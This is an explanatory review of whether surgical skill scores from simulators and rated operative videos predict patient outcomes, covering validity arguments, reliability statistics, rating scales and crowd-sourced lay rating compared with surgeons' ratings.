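# Surgical skill scores and patient outcomes: the evidence from simulators and rated operative video

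## What a surgical skill score is expected to predict

A surgical skill score is a number that a rater or a computer gives to a person's performance on a simulator or in a recorded operation. The simulator may be a virtual-reality console or a box with a camera inside, in which a trainee moves small objects or ties knots with long instruments. Most recordings come from keyhole and robotic surgery, where the surgeon already works from a camera image. Other surgeons usually rate the recordings on a scale. Most scores concern technical skill, which is how well a surgeon handles instruments and tissue and carries out the steps of an operation. The practical question is whether patients do better when their surgeon scores well on a simulator or a rated video.

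Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, describe simulator assessments as surrogates almost by definition, since educators want to know how people would perform in real life. The real result that a score should predict, such as a complication within 30 days, is called the criterion. The step from performance in the assessed situation to performance or results in real practice is called extrapolation.

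Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, distinguishes two meanings of "criterion" in testing generally. It can mean the performance for which the test is a proxy, or something that should be related to the test without being the same thing. Both occur in surgery. When trainees perform a simulated gallbladder removal and then a real one, the simulator score is a proxy for the score on the real operation, so ideally the two agree closely. Complications are the second kind of criterion, because they depend on the patient's heart, the anaesthetist and the ward nurses as well as the surgeon's skill. Even a flawless measure of technical skill would therefore predict them only in part.

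### From the simulator to the patient

Performance on a simulator is expected to predict performance in the operating room, which is expected to predict results for patients. Studies test different parts of this claim. Some researchers score trainees on a simulator and then have raters score the same people in real operations, which shows whether simulator performance carries over to the operating room but doesn't measure patient results. Others rate recordings of real operations and compare the ratings with the surgeons' complication rates, without using simulators. A study can also test the whole claim by comparing simulator scores directly with patient results. If it finds no relationship, however, it is unclear whether the simulator failed to reflect operating performance or operating performance made little difference to the patients.

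A very common study design gives the same simulator task to students and experienced surgeons and shows that the experienced surgeons score higher. This doesn't test any part of the chain. Cook and Hatala report that 306 of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment made such comparisons, and that 138 of those offered no other evidence. They explain the weakness with an imaginary suturing test that measures sterile technique instead of suturing. Senior doctors would still outscore students on it, because they are better at both. The comparison is informative mainly when experts do no better than beginners, which suggests a problem with the test.

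Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats validation as an argument for a particular use of a score, and extrapolation is one of the four inferences that argument needs. Scoring is the inference that the score reflects what happened in the performance, which fails if the raters misread the scale. Generalization is the inference that other raters and other tasks of the same kind would have given a similar score; a single video from a good day may not support it. Extrapolation is the inference from the assessed situation to real practice. The decision, also called implications, is the inference that the score justifies an action, such as letting a trainee operate alone. This last inference can fail even when the other three hold. Cook and Hatala compare the prostate-specific antigen test, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer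 but is no longer widely recommended for screening, because it leads to needless biopsies and to treatment that often does not help. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a practical guide to Kane's framework, advises researchers to concentrate on the most questionable assumption in the sequence. For a score meant to predict patient outcomes, that is usually extrapolation.

### Predicting results and improving them

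A claim that skill scores matter for patients may be a forecast that surgeons with higher scores have patients who do better. Or it may be a claim about training, that if practice raises a surgeon's score, that surgeon's patients will do better than they otherwise would have. The forecast can hold because of anything that accompanies the score, but the training claim holds only if the practised skill is a cause of the results.

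A surgical skill score can predict patient outcomes even if training that raises the score doesn't improve them. For example, surgeons who tie knots quickly in a box trainer might have fewer complications because they have operated for twenty years, which made them fast and also taught them which patients not to operate on. Knot-tying speed would then be a good predictor of complications. But a month of drills might bring a beginner up to the same speed without improving their choice of patients, so their complication rate would stay the same.

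Some American schools used readiness tests to pick out children who should spend an extra year in preschool or a preparatory kindergarten. Shepard argues that a correlation between the test and later school performance could not justify this. Justifying it required evidence that low-scoring children did better with the extra year than without it, but the comparative studies found no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

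A skill can also matter even when scores on it do not predict performance. Shepard's examples are a written driving test and a strength test for firefighters, whose scores need not correlate with later performance once everyone on the job has passed a minimum. Firefighters still need the strength, but the people who lack it are missing from the data because they did not pass the test. Similarly, a hospital might prevent many injuries by requiring every resident to practise on a simulator up to a fixed standard, even if differences in score above that standard do not predict outcomes.

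Testing the training claim therefore means comparing trained and untrained people, ideally allocated at random. A transfer trial does this by training some participants on a simulator and then comparing both groups in real operations. Much of the simulation literature concerns training, and it uses the same chain under other names. McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes*, label results in the training laboratory T1, better care practices T2 and better patient health T3. Griswold-Theodorson, Ponnuru and colleagues, in *Beyond the simulation laboratory*, add T4 for costs and other value. Vermylen, Cohen and Cook (2025), in *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills*, likewise separate skill, behaviour in practice and effects on patients. Reviews like these are relevant to decisions about buying simulators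 and running courses. They are poor support for using a score to sort safe surgeons from unsafe ones, because a group can improve after a course even if its members' individual scores predict nothing.

The two claims also interfere with each other. Shepard cites the psychologist Lee Cronbach's point that a selection test that predicts performance may still be unfair if a short course for low scorers would make its predictions wrong. A hospital that turns away a surgeon because of a low simulator score should know whether two weeks of practice would have changed the prediction.

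### Reading the numbers

An invented study of forty surgeons, each with one rated video and 100 patients, can illustrate most of the statistics. The surgeons' complication rates average 10 per cent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them have rates between 6 and 14 per cent.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship. If the correlation between video score and complication rate is −0.3, surgeons with higher scores tend to have fewer complications, and differences in score account for 9 per cent (−0.3 squared) of the variation in complication rates between surgeons. Correlations are weaker when the link is indirect. If simulator scores correlate at 0.5 with operating performance, which correlates at −0.3 with complications,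 and simulator scores have no other connection with complications, they will correlate with complications at only 0.5 × −0.3, or −0.15.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty due to chance; if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. With forty surgeons, the interval around a correlation of −0.3 runs from about −0.56 to 0.01, so the data are compatible with a strong relation and, just barely, with none. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 in either direction, a study needs roughly 85 surgeons, and for a correlation of 0.15 it needs about 350.

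Many surgical papers instead compare the top and bottom quartiles of surgeons by score, leaving out the middle half. If scores and complication rates both follow a bell curve, the invented data would give complication rates of about 8.5 per cent for the ten highest scorers and 11.5 per cent for the ten lowest. This difference sounds more impressive than "9 per cent of the variation", but both describe the same relation.

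An odds ratio expresses such a difference as one number. The odds of a complication are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who do not, which is 115 to 885 for the low scorers' 1,000 patients and 85 to 915 for the high scorers'. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.4, where 1 would mean no difference. When the outcome is common, an odds ratio looks larger than most readers expect. For example, a rate of 60 per cent is one and a half times a rate of 40 per cent, but the odds ratio is 2.25.

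The size of an odds ratio also depends on the unit of the score. In *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia*, candidates who passed a simulated examination had 7.9 times the odds of passing a real-life one, with a confidence interval from 2.6 to 24.2. Each extra point on the simulated examination had an odds ratio of 1.46, so a gap of five points would multiply the odds by almost seven.

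Confidence intervals in surgical studies can also be too narrow if the analyst treats patients of the same surgeon as independent observations. Those patients usually share a hospital as well as a surgeon. The quartile comparison includes 2,000 patients but only twenty surgeons. If the analyst treats all the patients as independent, the interval around the odds ratio of 1.4 runs from 1.04 to 1.88 and excludes 1. With surgeons as the unit, the interval around the three-point difference in rates runs from slightly below zero to more than six points. In studies of this kind, the number of surgeons is therefore worth checking before the number of patients.

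Risk adjustment accounts for the fact that some surgeons operate on sicker patients. Analysts use patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics to estimate how many complications an average surgeon would have had with the same patients, then compare that estimate with the actual number. If a surgeon has 12 complications in 100 patients and the model predicts 15, the ratio is 0.8. Multiplying that by the overall complication rate of 10 per cent gives a risk-adjusted rate of 8 per cent. A colleague with 9 complications where the model predicts 6 has a risk-adjusted rate of 15 per cent, so the surgeon who looked worse before adjustment looks better after it. However, the adjustment can account only for recorded patient characteristics, and a rate based on few operations is still strongly affected by chance.

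### Who relies on the scores, and what a mistake costs

Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues (2026) name several uses for ratings of operative skill: feedback during training, decisions about competence at the end of training, credentialling, and admission of surgeons to randomized trials of operations. Their *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, from a European and an American society of endoscopic surgeons, also warns that many existing tools lack robust validity data. How much this matters depends on the use. Cook and Hatala work through the evidence for a lumbar puncture checklist and judge it sufficient for deciding who may make a first supervised attempt on a patient, but insufficient for certifying neurologists to do the procedure alone. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic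 setup* similarly finds a checklist for preparing a surgical robot good enough for feedback but not yet for accreditation.

Errors in a skill score do the least harm in training programmes. A resident whose score is misleadingly high is still supervised, at least for a while, and one whose score is misleadingly low loses weeks to extra practice. Errors do more harm as supervision decreases. The American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025) requires the director of a residency programme to attest that an applicant has sufficient technical skill, among other things, before the applicant may take the board's examinations.

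A certifying board that makes a mistake can hold up the career of a safe surgeon after years of training, or certify an unsafe one who may practise for decades. The American Board of Surgery gives a written and an oral examination, and a separate examination supplies the skill score. According to the American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology's page *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS)*, candidates in general surgery must take the FLS examination, which includes tasks in a box trainer, before the written one. The surgical board does not present its certificate as proof of competence in the full range of complex procedures, and it leaves decisions about who may perform which operations to local bodies.

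Those local bodies are mostly hospitals. The board recommends that they base their decisions on training, experience, patient outcomes relative to peers, and certification. It does not list skill scores separately. A hospital that adds a skill score risks restricting the wrong surgeons. In the invented study, with a correlation of −0.3, about four of the ten lowest-scoring surgeons would also be among the ten with the highest complication rates. If the hospital restricted all ten low scorers, about six of them would be surgeons outside the high-complication group, and it would miss about six surgeons in that group. The restricted surgeons' patients would then go to others on the staff, possibly including the surgeons it had missed.

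## Scoring an operation from video

A keyhole operation can last several hours, and a study that compares skill with complications may need recordings from dozens of surgeons. Researchers have to decide which minutes raters watch, what raters score, and how to divide the ratings among surgeons and operations.

Open surgery is much harder to film than keyhole surgery. *Development and application of quality assurance methods for interventions in randomised controlled trials* (Blencowe, King and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that compared open and keyhole-assisted removal of the gullet and required surgeons to submit videos before they joined. For the open operations, the team tried a head-mounted sports camera, a miniature camera and a camera built into the operating light. The pictures were distorted or hard to focus, or the surgeons' heads and hands blocked the view. These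 problems persisted even with a medical photographer's help, so the team dropped the video requirement for open surgery.

### Whole operations, single steps and edited clips

*Validity of video-based intraoperative self-assessment by surgical trainees* (Balvardi, 2021) reviewed 11 studies that compared practising surgeons' video scores with their patients' outcomes. Raters watched the whole operation in five studies and selected steps in another five; the review has no entry for the eleventh. Rating a single step takes less time, so the same raters can score more operations. It makes most sense when the outcome of interest arises mainly in that step. A study of leaks after bowel surgery would naturally rate the anastomosis, where the surgeon joins the two ends of the bowel. However, a perfectly stitched join can still leak if the surgeon damaged its blood supply earlier in the operation,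 and a rater who sees only the stitching will miss the damage.

*Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) lists 55 studies of video rating in keyhole surgery and labels all but seven as using whole operations. These labels are not always dependable. The review labels one study of gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation, as using whole operations, while Balvardi's review labels the same study as using edited critical steps.

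Editing saves more time, and there is some evidence that it does little harm. For *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System), a tool* for gynaecological surgery, two experts scored 17 operations at full length and again in versions cut to four minutes. Average scores were similar, and the intraclass correlation between the two versions was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts generally agreed better with each other on the short versions, but they had less footage to disagree about, so this doesn't mean they learned more about the surgeon. Seventeen videos are also too few to show how often editing removes the one serious mistake in an operation. Whoever edits the recordings should at least follow a written rule and not know which patients had complications.

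### Four kinds of rating tool

**Global scales** describe how a surgeon works, in terms that fit almost any operation. The best known is the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), a set of five-point items such as respect for tissue, instrument handling, and flow of the operation. On the usual version of the respect-for-tissue item, a 1 means frequent unnecessary force or damage from poor use of instruments, a 3 means careful handling with occasional accidental damage, and a 5 means consistently appropriate handling with minimal damage. Scores of 2 and 4 have no description, so raters have to decide for themselves what they mean.

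In a gallbladder removal, for example, a surgeon who tears the gallbladder several times by pulling too hard, and twice makes the liver bleed with the shaft of an instrument, might get a 2 despite handling the tissue gently in between. A surgeon who makes one small tear at a difficult moment and otherwise causes no bleeding that needs attention might get a 4. But the form has no rule for how many tears separate a 2 from a 3. In the gullet trial, where the form defined only the 3, three assessors gave the same video a 1, a 2 and a 4 for respect for tissue.

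The Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) serves the same purpose in robotic surgery. Its six items are depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, sensitivity to force, control of the robot, and autonomy. Video raters often leave out autonomy because a recording seldom shows how much help the surgeon had.

Six of the 11 outcome studies in Balvardi's review used OSATS, mostly in modified form. Balvardi notes that most available tools were developed for trainees and focus on manual skill, with little about judgement and decisions. A surgeon who cut the wrong duct with good technique could still score well on every OSATS item mentioned above.

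**Procedure-specific scales** are more likely to catch that mistake, because they follow the steps of one operation. For gallbladder removal, raters might score how adequately the surgeon dissected the artery to the gallbladder, and give a lower score if it bled. These scales are the most common kind in Grüter and colleagues' review, appearing in 31 of the 55 studies. They can miss problems their designers did not list, and a surgeon who uses a sound alternative technique may lose points. Scores for different operations are also hard to compare.

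Each operation needs its own scale, so there is often little evidence for any one scale. *How can surgical skills in laparoscopic colon surgery be objectively assessed*, a scoping review, found only two procedure-specific tools that researchers had compared with patient outcomes. They had compared many of the others only with the surgeon's level of training, which, for the reasons given earlier, is weak evidence. *Assessment methods in laparoscopic colorectal surgery* found few instruments that looked suitable for pass-or-fail decisions.

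Some tools combine general and procedure-specific items. Balvardi asked 11 trainees to score 35 videos of their own gallbladder operations with a combined tool and with one that had only general items. Only the combined tool's scores differed between simple and complex cases. She counts this in its favour, but it could be a problem in an outcome study. If hard cases lower the score, a surgeon who takes on difficult patients may look less skilled for that reason alone.

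**Error counts** record specific mistakes instead of the rater's overall impression. In Observational Clinical Human Reliability Analysis (OCHRA), the rater divides the operation into small steps and logs what went wrong in each, such as too much force or a cut in the wrong place. The Generic Error Rating Tool sorts errors by type of action, such as grasping or suturing, so raters can use it for different keyhole operations. It also separates errors from the events they cause, such as bleeding.

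Scoring errors from video is slow. For *Deep learning prediction of error and skill in robotic prostatectomy suturing*, researchers logged 2,507 errors in 266 minutes of video, more than nine a minute. Logging the errors and scoring the video with OSATS and GEARS took one rater an estimated 100 hours, or over 22 hours for each hour of footage. Most errors at that rate must be trivial, and a simple total gives a slightly misplaced needle the same weight as a torn vein. Totals also rise with the length of the operation, so a rate is usually fairer. Even rates are hard to compare between studies if researchers define errors differently. Kalantar Motamedi, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *Technical performance assessment of robotic surgery*, found explicit definitions in only 104 of 185 studies.

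**Checklists of technique** record whether the surgeon did particular things. In the gullet trial, assessors marked the dissection around each of 11 anatomical structures as complete, incomplete or not performed. They marked it as complete around the right crus, a band of muscle in the diaphragm, in 92 of 96 ratings, but around the left lung in only 28. Such a checklist is useful for checking whether everyone in a trial performed the same operation. But a rough dissection and a delicate one can both be complete, so the checklist misses the quality that OSATS is meant to capture. It also needs an outside observer. Blencowe and colleagues found that surgeons' own forms consistently reported better adherence to the key steps than assessors could see in photographs, although many sets of photographs were incomplete.

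### Why agreement about a video is not enough

Suppose ten raters watch a recording and nearly all give it a 4. Their agreement applies only to that operation. The patient may have been slim, with easy anatomy, or the surgeon may have had an unusually good assistant. Ten raters watching the same surgeon's next operation might agree just as closely on a 3. Adding an eleventh rater to the first video would not reveal this difference.

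Generalizability theory is a statistical method that deals with this problem by dividing the variation in scores among its sources. In an invented set of ratings, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between surgeons' long-run average scores is 0.5. The variance between one surgeon's videos is 0.3. Differences between raters, together with everything else unexplained, contribute 0.6. Reliability is the share of the variation in the final scores that reflects real differences between surgeons:

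reliability = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3 ÷ number of videos + 0.6 ÷ total number of ratings)

| Invented design, per surgeon | Total ratings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One video, one rating | 1 | 0.36 |
| One video, ten ratings | 10 | 0.58 |
| One video, unlimited ratings | unlimited | 0.63 |
| Five videos, two ratings each | 10 | 0.81 |
| Ten videos, one rating each | 10 | 0.85 |

Ten ratings of one video give a reliability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.06), or about 0.58. Spreading the same ten ratings over five videos gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.06 + 0.06), or about 0.81. With a single video, reliability cannot exceed 0.63 however many raters score it, because adding raters does not reduce the difference between that operation and the surgeon's usual work.

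As a description of the one video, though, the average of the ten ratings has a reliability of 0.93 (0.8 ÷ 0.86), because differences between videos now count as real differences. An article that reports only this figure may be accurate about its raters but still give readers far too much confidence in its surgeon scores.

The calculation assumes that the errors in different ratings are independent. If a strict rater scores all five of one surgeon's videos and a lenient rater scores all five of another's, the difference in strictness doesn't average out. Researchers can avoid this by having the same raters score every surgeon. Otherwise, they can mix the assignments and adjust for each rater's strictness.

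Low reliability also weakens the measured correlation between scores and outcomes. If surgeons' true skill correlated at −0.4 with their complication rates, scores with a reliability of 0.58 would correlate on average at about −0.3, and scores with a reliability of 0.81 at about −0.36, even if the complication rates contained no error. A study with one video per surgeon can therefore miss a real relation.

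Some outcome studies assess the operation rather than the surgeon. In six of Balvardi's 11 studies, researchers had a video for each patient and could compare the score for an operation with that patient's recovery. A surgeon's unusually bad day is then part of what they want to measure. In the invented example, one rating of each video would have a reliability of 0.57 for this purpose and two ratings 0.73, so extra raters help considerably. In the other five studies, each surgeon submitted one video (up to two in one study), usually of their own choosing. The one-video problem arises in these studies because researchers compared that score with results from many other operations.

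Two of the outcome studies listed by Grüter and colleagues differed greatly in how many reviewers they used and how many videos they had from each surgeon. One, on sleeve gastrectomy (removal of much of the stomach for weight loss), had 52 reviewers for 30 videos from 30 surgeons, one each. The other, on rectal cancer surgery, had one reviewer for 176 videos from 34 surgeons, about five each. With the invented variances, a surgeon's average score would have a reliability of at most 0.63 in the first design and about 0.74 in the second, provided the lone reviewer did not consistently favour or dislike certain surgeons' styles.

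### How many videos each surgeon needs

Real variances differ between operations and groups of surgeons, so there is no standard number of videos. *Use of Generalizability Theory for Exploring Reliability of and Sources of Variance* (2021) combined studies of medical and surgical technical skills. Differences between the people assessed accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in scores, not far from the 36 per cent in the invented example, and the pooled reliability was 0.65. The studies generally needed more performances than assessors to reach adequate reliability, which supports spending rating time on additional operations rather than on additional assessors.

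The largest estimates of how many assessments a reliable score needs come from studies of trainees. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of a workplace-based assessment for the United States general surgical trainees' intraoperative performance*, analysed ratings of 4,616 residents, which supervisors and residents entered in a phone app after operating together. A reliability of 0.8 required 10 different procedures for second-year residents and 17 for fifth-year residents. An earlier analysis of the same app counted ratings instead of different procedures, and found that 40 were needed for performance and 60 for autonomy. None of these numbers transfers directly to video, because a supervisor in the room can see more than a recording shows and knows who is operating.

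The number of raters needed can also vary greatly between tasks. In *The Utility of Peers and Trained Raters in Technical Skill-based Assessment* (2022), two raters were enough for trainees' hand-sewn bowel joins, but stapled joins needed more than 11 faculty raters. A plausible reason is that the stapler forms much of the join, which leaves fewer visible differences between trainees. A study that bases its number of raters on another operation may therefore have too few.

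Estimates for practising surgeons are much scarcer, and these surgeons will probably need more videos than trainees do. Sun and colleagues attribute the higher number for senior residents to their being more alike. Small real differences take more observations to distinguish from chance. Qualified surgeons may be more alike still. In the gullet trial, assessors gave a 3 or a 4 for respect for tissue in 86 of 96 ratings. If the variance between surgeons in the invented example were 0.2 instead of 0.5, reaching a reliability of 0.8 with two ratings per video would take 12 videos per surgeon instead of five.

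Few studies of practising surgeons collect many videos of each surgeon. *Measuring to Improve*, from a Michigan urology collaborative, collected more than most, with 76 clips from 12 surgeons, or about six each. Surgeons and lay reviewers rated the clips, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for each surgeon. But the clips came from four different parts of a prostate operation, so they show less repetition of any one step than the total suggests. Using many raters but only one video per surgeon is still common, even in recent studies of trainees. In *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic Surgery*, published in 2026, seven experts assessed the videos, but each trainee contributed only one, from an operation on an animal.

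A research team can use a pilot study to estimate how many videos and ratings it needs. The pilot needs a reasonable number of surgeons and several videos from each, because with only one video per surgeon the team cannot distinguish a surgeon's usual standard from an unusually good performance. Each video needs at least two ratings.

### Training the raters

Six of the 11 outcome studies in Balvardi's review described an attempt to train raters. Of the five that used peer raters, meaning other practising surgeons, only one did. Surgeons don't learn the difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 from performing an operation, and untrained raters may each apply the standard of their own hospital.

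*Intraoperative robotic-assisted low anterior rectal resection performance assessment using procedure-specific binary metrics* describes how two colorectal surgeons were trained to score videos with the binary metrics and GEARS. In eight hours of online meetings, they studied the definitions and discussed how to score unedited recordings of surgeons with different levels of expertise. They then practised independently until they agreed on at least 80 per cent of their scores before rating the study's videos.

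Two raters can meet an 80 per cent agreement threshold by chance when most answers are the same. If each ticks "yes" on a random 90 per cent of a checklist's items, they will agree on 82 per cent of the items on average. A report should therefore include a measure that allows for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, or at least show how often raters agreed on the steps that went wrong.

Two raters' scores can correlate highly even when one rater is consistently stricter. In the prostate suturing study, two raters' OSATS scores on ten practice videos correlated at 0.95 but differed by 2.1 points on average. Such a difference matters little if both raters score everyone and the study only ranks surgeons, but it can decide who passes an examination. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, one of two experienced surgeons tended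 to score several points lower than the other, despite earlier training, and the researchers warned that the wrong people could fail if a pass mark were used.

Training also can't guarantee that raters pay attention through hours of video. In *Validity, reliability and support for implementation of independence-scaled procedural assessment in laparoscopic surgery*, the researchers excluded a rater who had given every item the same score on four of nine forms. Checking for identical scores takes minutes, but researchers should set the rule for excluding forms before anyone compares the scores with patients' results, so that those results can't influence which ratings are kept.

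## Lay raters compared with surgeons

Surgeons who rate videos have to fit the work around their own operating, so even a modest set of recordings can take them months. In crowd rating, people with no medical training watch short clips online and score them on a general scale such as GEARS, and researchers average dozens of scores for each clip. If those averages were as good as surgeons' ratings, researchers could assess each surgeon on several videos instead of one.

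### How crowd rating works

Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, tested crowd rating on eight keyhole operations to remove the gullet. The recordings averaged three and a half hours, and the researchers cut each into eight clips of under ten minutes, one for each phase of the operation. C-SATS, a commercial rating company in Seattle, recruited the raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers had to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 95 per cent on earlier tasks. They watched a training video and took a screening test, in which they compared a good and a poor performance on a practice model. Crowd studies can also include attention checks, such as an instruction to leave one question blank, to catch people who click through without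 watching.

About 31 workers scored each clip on the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS), a scale for keyhole surgery much like GEARS. They rated depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and tissue handling from 1 to 5. The crowd rated more than 330 hours of video in under two days. Nine specialist surgeons took three and a half months to rate about 72 hours of clips and full recordings. Crowds are also cheap. Researchers paid workers 75 cents a survey to rate bladder repairs in live pigs.

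### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging many lay ratings can give a precise score even if each rating is very imprecise. Suppose a lay rater's errors on the GEARS scale, which runs from 5 to 25 without the autonomy item, have a standard deviation of 3 points. If different raters' errors are independent, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 3 divided by the square root of the number of raters, or 0.55 points for 30 raters. About 95 per cent of such averages would then fall within 1.1 points of the score an unlimited crowd would give. Ketel and colleagues set a minimum of 30 workers per clip on similar reasoning, aiming for a margin of one point.

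But precision doesn't help if laypeople all make the same mistake. A surgeon may separate tissue with smooth, confident movements along the wrong layer. If laypeople tend to give this a 21 and surgeons a 14, the average score from 3,000 lay raters will still be about 21.

The damage to a study depends on how much the shared error varies from video to video. If it is unrelated to skill, the highest correlation that crowd scores can reach with skill is:

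√(variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of shared error))

The ceiling is 0.71 when the two variances are equal and 0.5 when the variance of the shared error is three times the other. Adding raters does not raise the ceiling in either case.

Lay raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all make the same mistake. *Evaluating the evaluators* (Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues, 2025) used C-SATS for a study of robotic surgery. The company reported inter-rater reliabilities above 0.9 but was unable to disclose the underlying data. Even if those figures are right, they show only that more raters of the same kind would give similar scores.

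### From practice tasks to real operations

Much of the early evidence came from practice models and animals. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, White, Kowalewski and colleagues described crowd rating as a valid way to distinguish levels of basic robotic skill. Ketel and colleagues reviewed this and similar work, including studies by Chen and colleagues (2014) and Holst and colleagues (2015), and described the agreement between crowds and experts as moderate to good. Of the 32 studies of crowd rating published by April 2021, most reported moderate to very strong correlations with experts, but six found a questionable correlation or no significant one. The favourable studies are less independent than their number suggests. For example, Thomas Lendvay co-wrote Chen's study, White's study and the first large test on real operations.

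That test was *Measuring to Improve*, the Michigan study of robotic prostate removal. Its first author, Khurshid Ghani, told Urology Times that nobody had previously used a crowd to assess real surgery. Twenty-five surgeons produced 351 ratings in 15 days, and 680 lay reviewers produced 2,990 in 38 hours. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.78 for general robotic skill and 0.74 for sewing the bladder to the urethra. These correlations are strong, but if they were calculated across the 12 surgeons being rated, the confidence interval around 0.78 would run from about 0.37 to 0.94.

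The scores themselves still differed. The surgeons' average GEARS scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7 when peers rated them, but only from 19.2 to 20.9 when the crowd did. If a hospital used peer ratings to set a pass mark of 18, at least one of these surgeons would fail on peer scores, but all of them would pass on crowd scores.

Agreement about the lowest scorers matters more when the goal is to find surgeons who need help. In the Michigan study, peers and the crowd consistently agreed on the order of the lower scorers, but the study ranked only twelve surgeons. In a larger group with bell-shaped scores and the same correlation of 0.78, about a third of the surgeons in the peers' lowest quarter would fall outside the crowd's lowest quarter. A hospital could use a crowd to decide whose videos its surgeons should review first, but it would still miss some of the surgeons who need help.

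In later studies of harder operations, lay raters have agreed with surgeons much less. In Ketel and colleagues' study of operations on the esophagus, surgeons and lay workers gave the clips the same average score, 14.34 out of 20, but hardly agreed on which clips were good. The intraclass correlation was 0.18 for clips and 0.42 for whole operations, with very wide confidence intervals. The surgeons' scores for clips ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the lay workers' from 12.8 to 15.6. The surgeons' range was wider partly because each of their scores averaged two ratings, compared with 31 for the lay workers, and averages of fewer ratings vary more. But when the researchers ranked the eight operations, the two groups agreed only on which was worst.

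The surgeons also scored the full recordings with a tool specific to this operation. Their clip scores correlated with these full-recording scores at 0.76, and the crowd's clip scores at 0.19. This comparison favors the surgeons, because the same people gave both sets of scores and may have carried an impression from one to the other. Eight operations are also too few to measure either correlation well. Ketel and colleagues still concluded that this operation is probably too difficult for laypeople to assess. They also cite a 2020 study by Deal, Scully and colleagues, which found low agreement between crowd ratings of surgical residents' operations and ratings by attending surgeons, the senior doctors who supervise residents.

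The lay raters in *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* were 149 volunteers from a Danish patient panel, rather than paid online workers. Their median age was 65. They received an explanation of the scale and an illustrated introduction to the anatomy, and each rated ten five-minute clips. A typical rating differed from the average of two trained surgeons' ratings by nearly six points on the 5-to-25 scale. The reliability between raters was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the surgeons. Volunteers with a background in health care, mostly care workers and nurses, were no closer to the surgeons' ratings than the other volunteers were.

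After each clip, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them. They said yes in 49 per cent of ratings of novices, who had never performed a robotic operation, and 52 per cent of ratings of experienced prostate surgeons.

The Danish researchers suggest that crowds did well in earlier studies partly because those studies compared people of very different ability on simple tasks. That seems plausible, but their own comparison slightly favored the surgeons. To test whether ratings could separate novices from experienced operators, they used the surgeons' total over three parts of the operation but the volunteers' ratings of each part separately, because the volunteers' ratings were too unreliable to combine. With five operators in each group, a difference is harder to detect from a single part than from the total. The volunteers' ratings did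 separate the two groups on one part, the dissection of the nerves beside the prostate.

Laverty and colleagues tested C-SATS as a customer would use it, with 48 surgeons submitting 70 videos of robotic gallbladder removals and groin hernia repairs. They call the ratings crowd-sourced but describe the raters as trained non-expert medical personnel, so the raters may have known more than the average online worker. For gallbladder removal, residents and fellows averaged 20.21 on GEARS and practising surgeons averaged 20.25. For hernia repair, the averages were 20.45 and 20.46. Scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, but not among surgeons with fewer than 50, the group a hospital would most want to test.

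No expert surgeons rated the same videos, so we can't tell whether the lay raters missed differences in skill. Senior residents who choose a representative recording of a routine case might look much like practising surgeons. Still, the standard deviation of all the scores was below half a point, so a pass mark would be hard to set.

### Crowd scores and patient outcomes

Crowd raters' agreement with surgeons is useful only if surgeons' ratings predict patient outcomes. Comparing crowd scores directly with outcomes would provide better evidence, but very few such comparisons exist.

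The Michigan group presented a study of lay ratings and patient outcomes at a conference in 2017. According to UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), 285 crowd workers rated edited clips of 29 surgeons sewing the bladder to the urethra, producing 867 ratings within four hours. The researchers then used a registry of 2,256 patients to compare risk-adjusted complication rates between the eight surgeons in the top quarter of scores and the seven in the bottom quarter. Patients of the higher-scoring surgeons were less likely to need their urinary catheter replaced or to return to hospital, but no less likely to have excessive blood loss.

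This pattern makes some surgical sense, because a poor join can leak and cause catheter problems, whereas much of the bleeding in this operation happens before the surgeon starts to sew. But the comparison involved fifteen surgeons who chose their own recordings, and UroToday did not report how large the differences were. The result is promising and needs to be published in full and repeated.

*Outcome prediction in bariatric surgery through video-based assessment* (2023) examined the relation between skill scores and outcomes in individual patients, using robotic sleeve gastrectomies from a single health system. One outcome was excess weight loss, which also depends on how patients eat after surgery.

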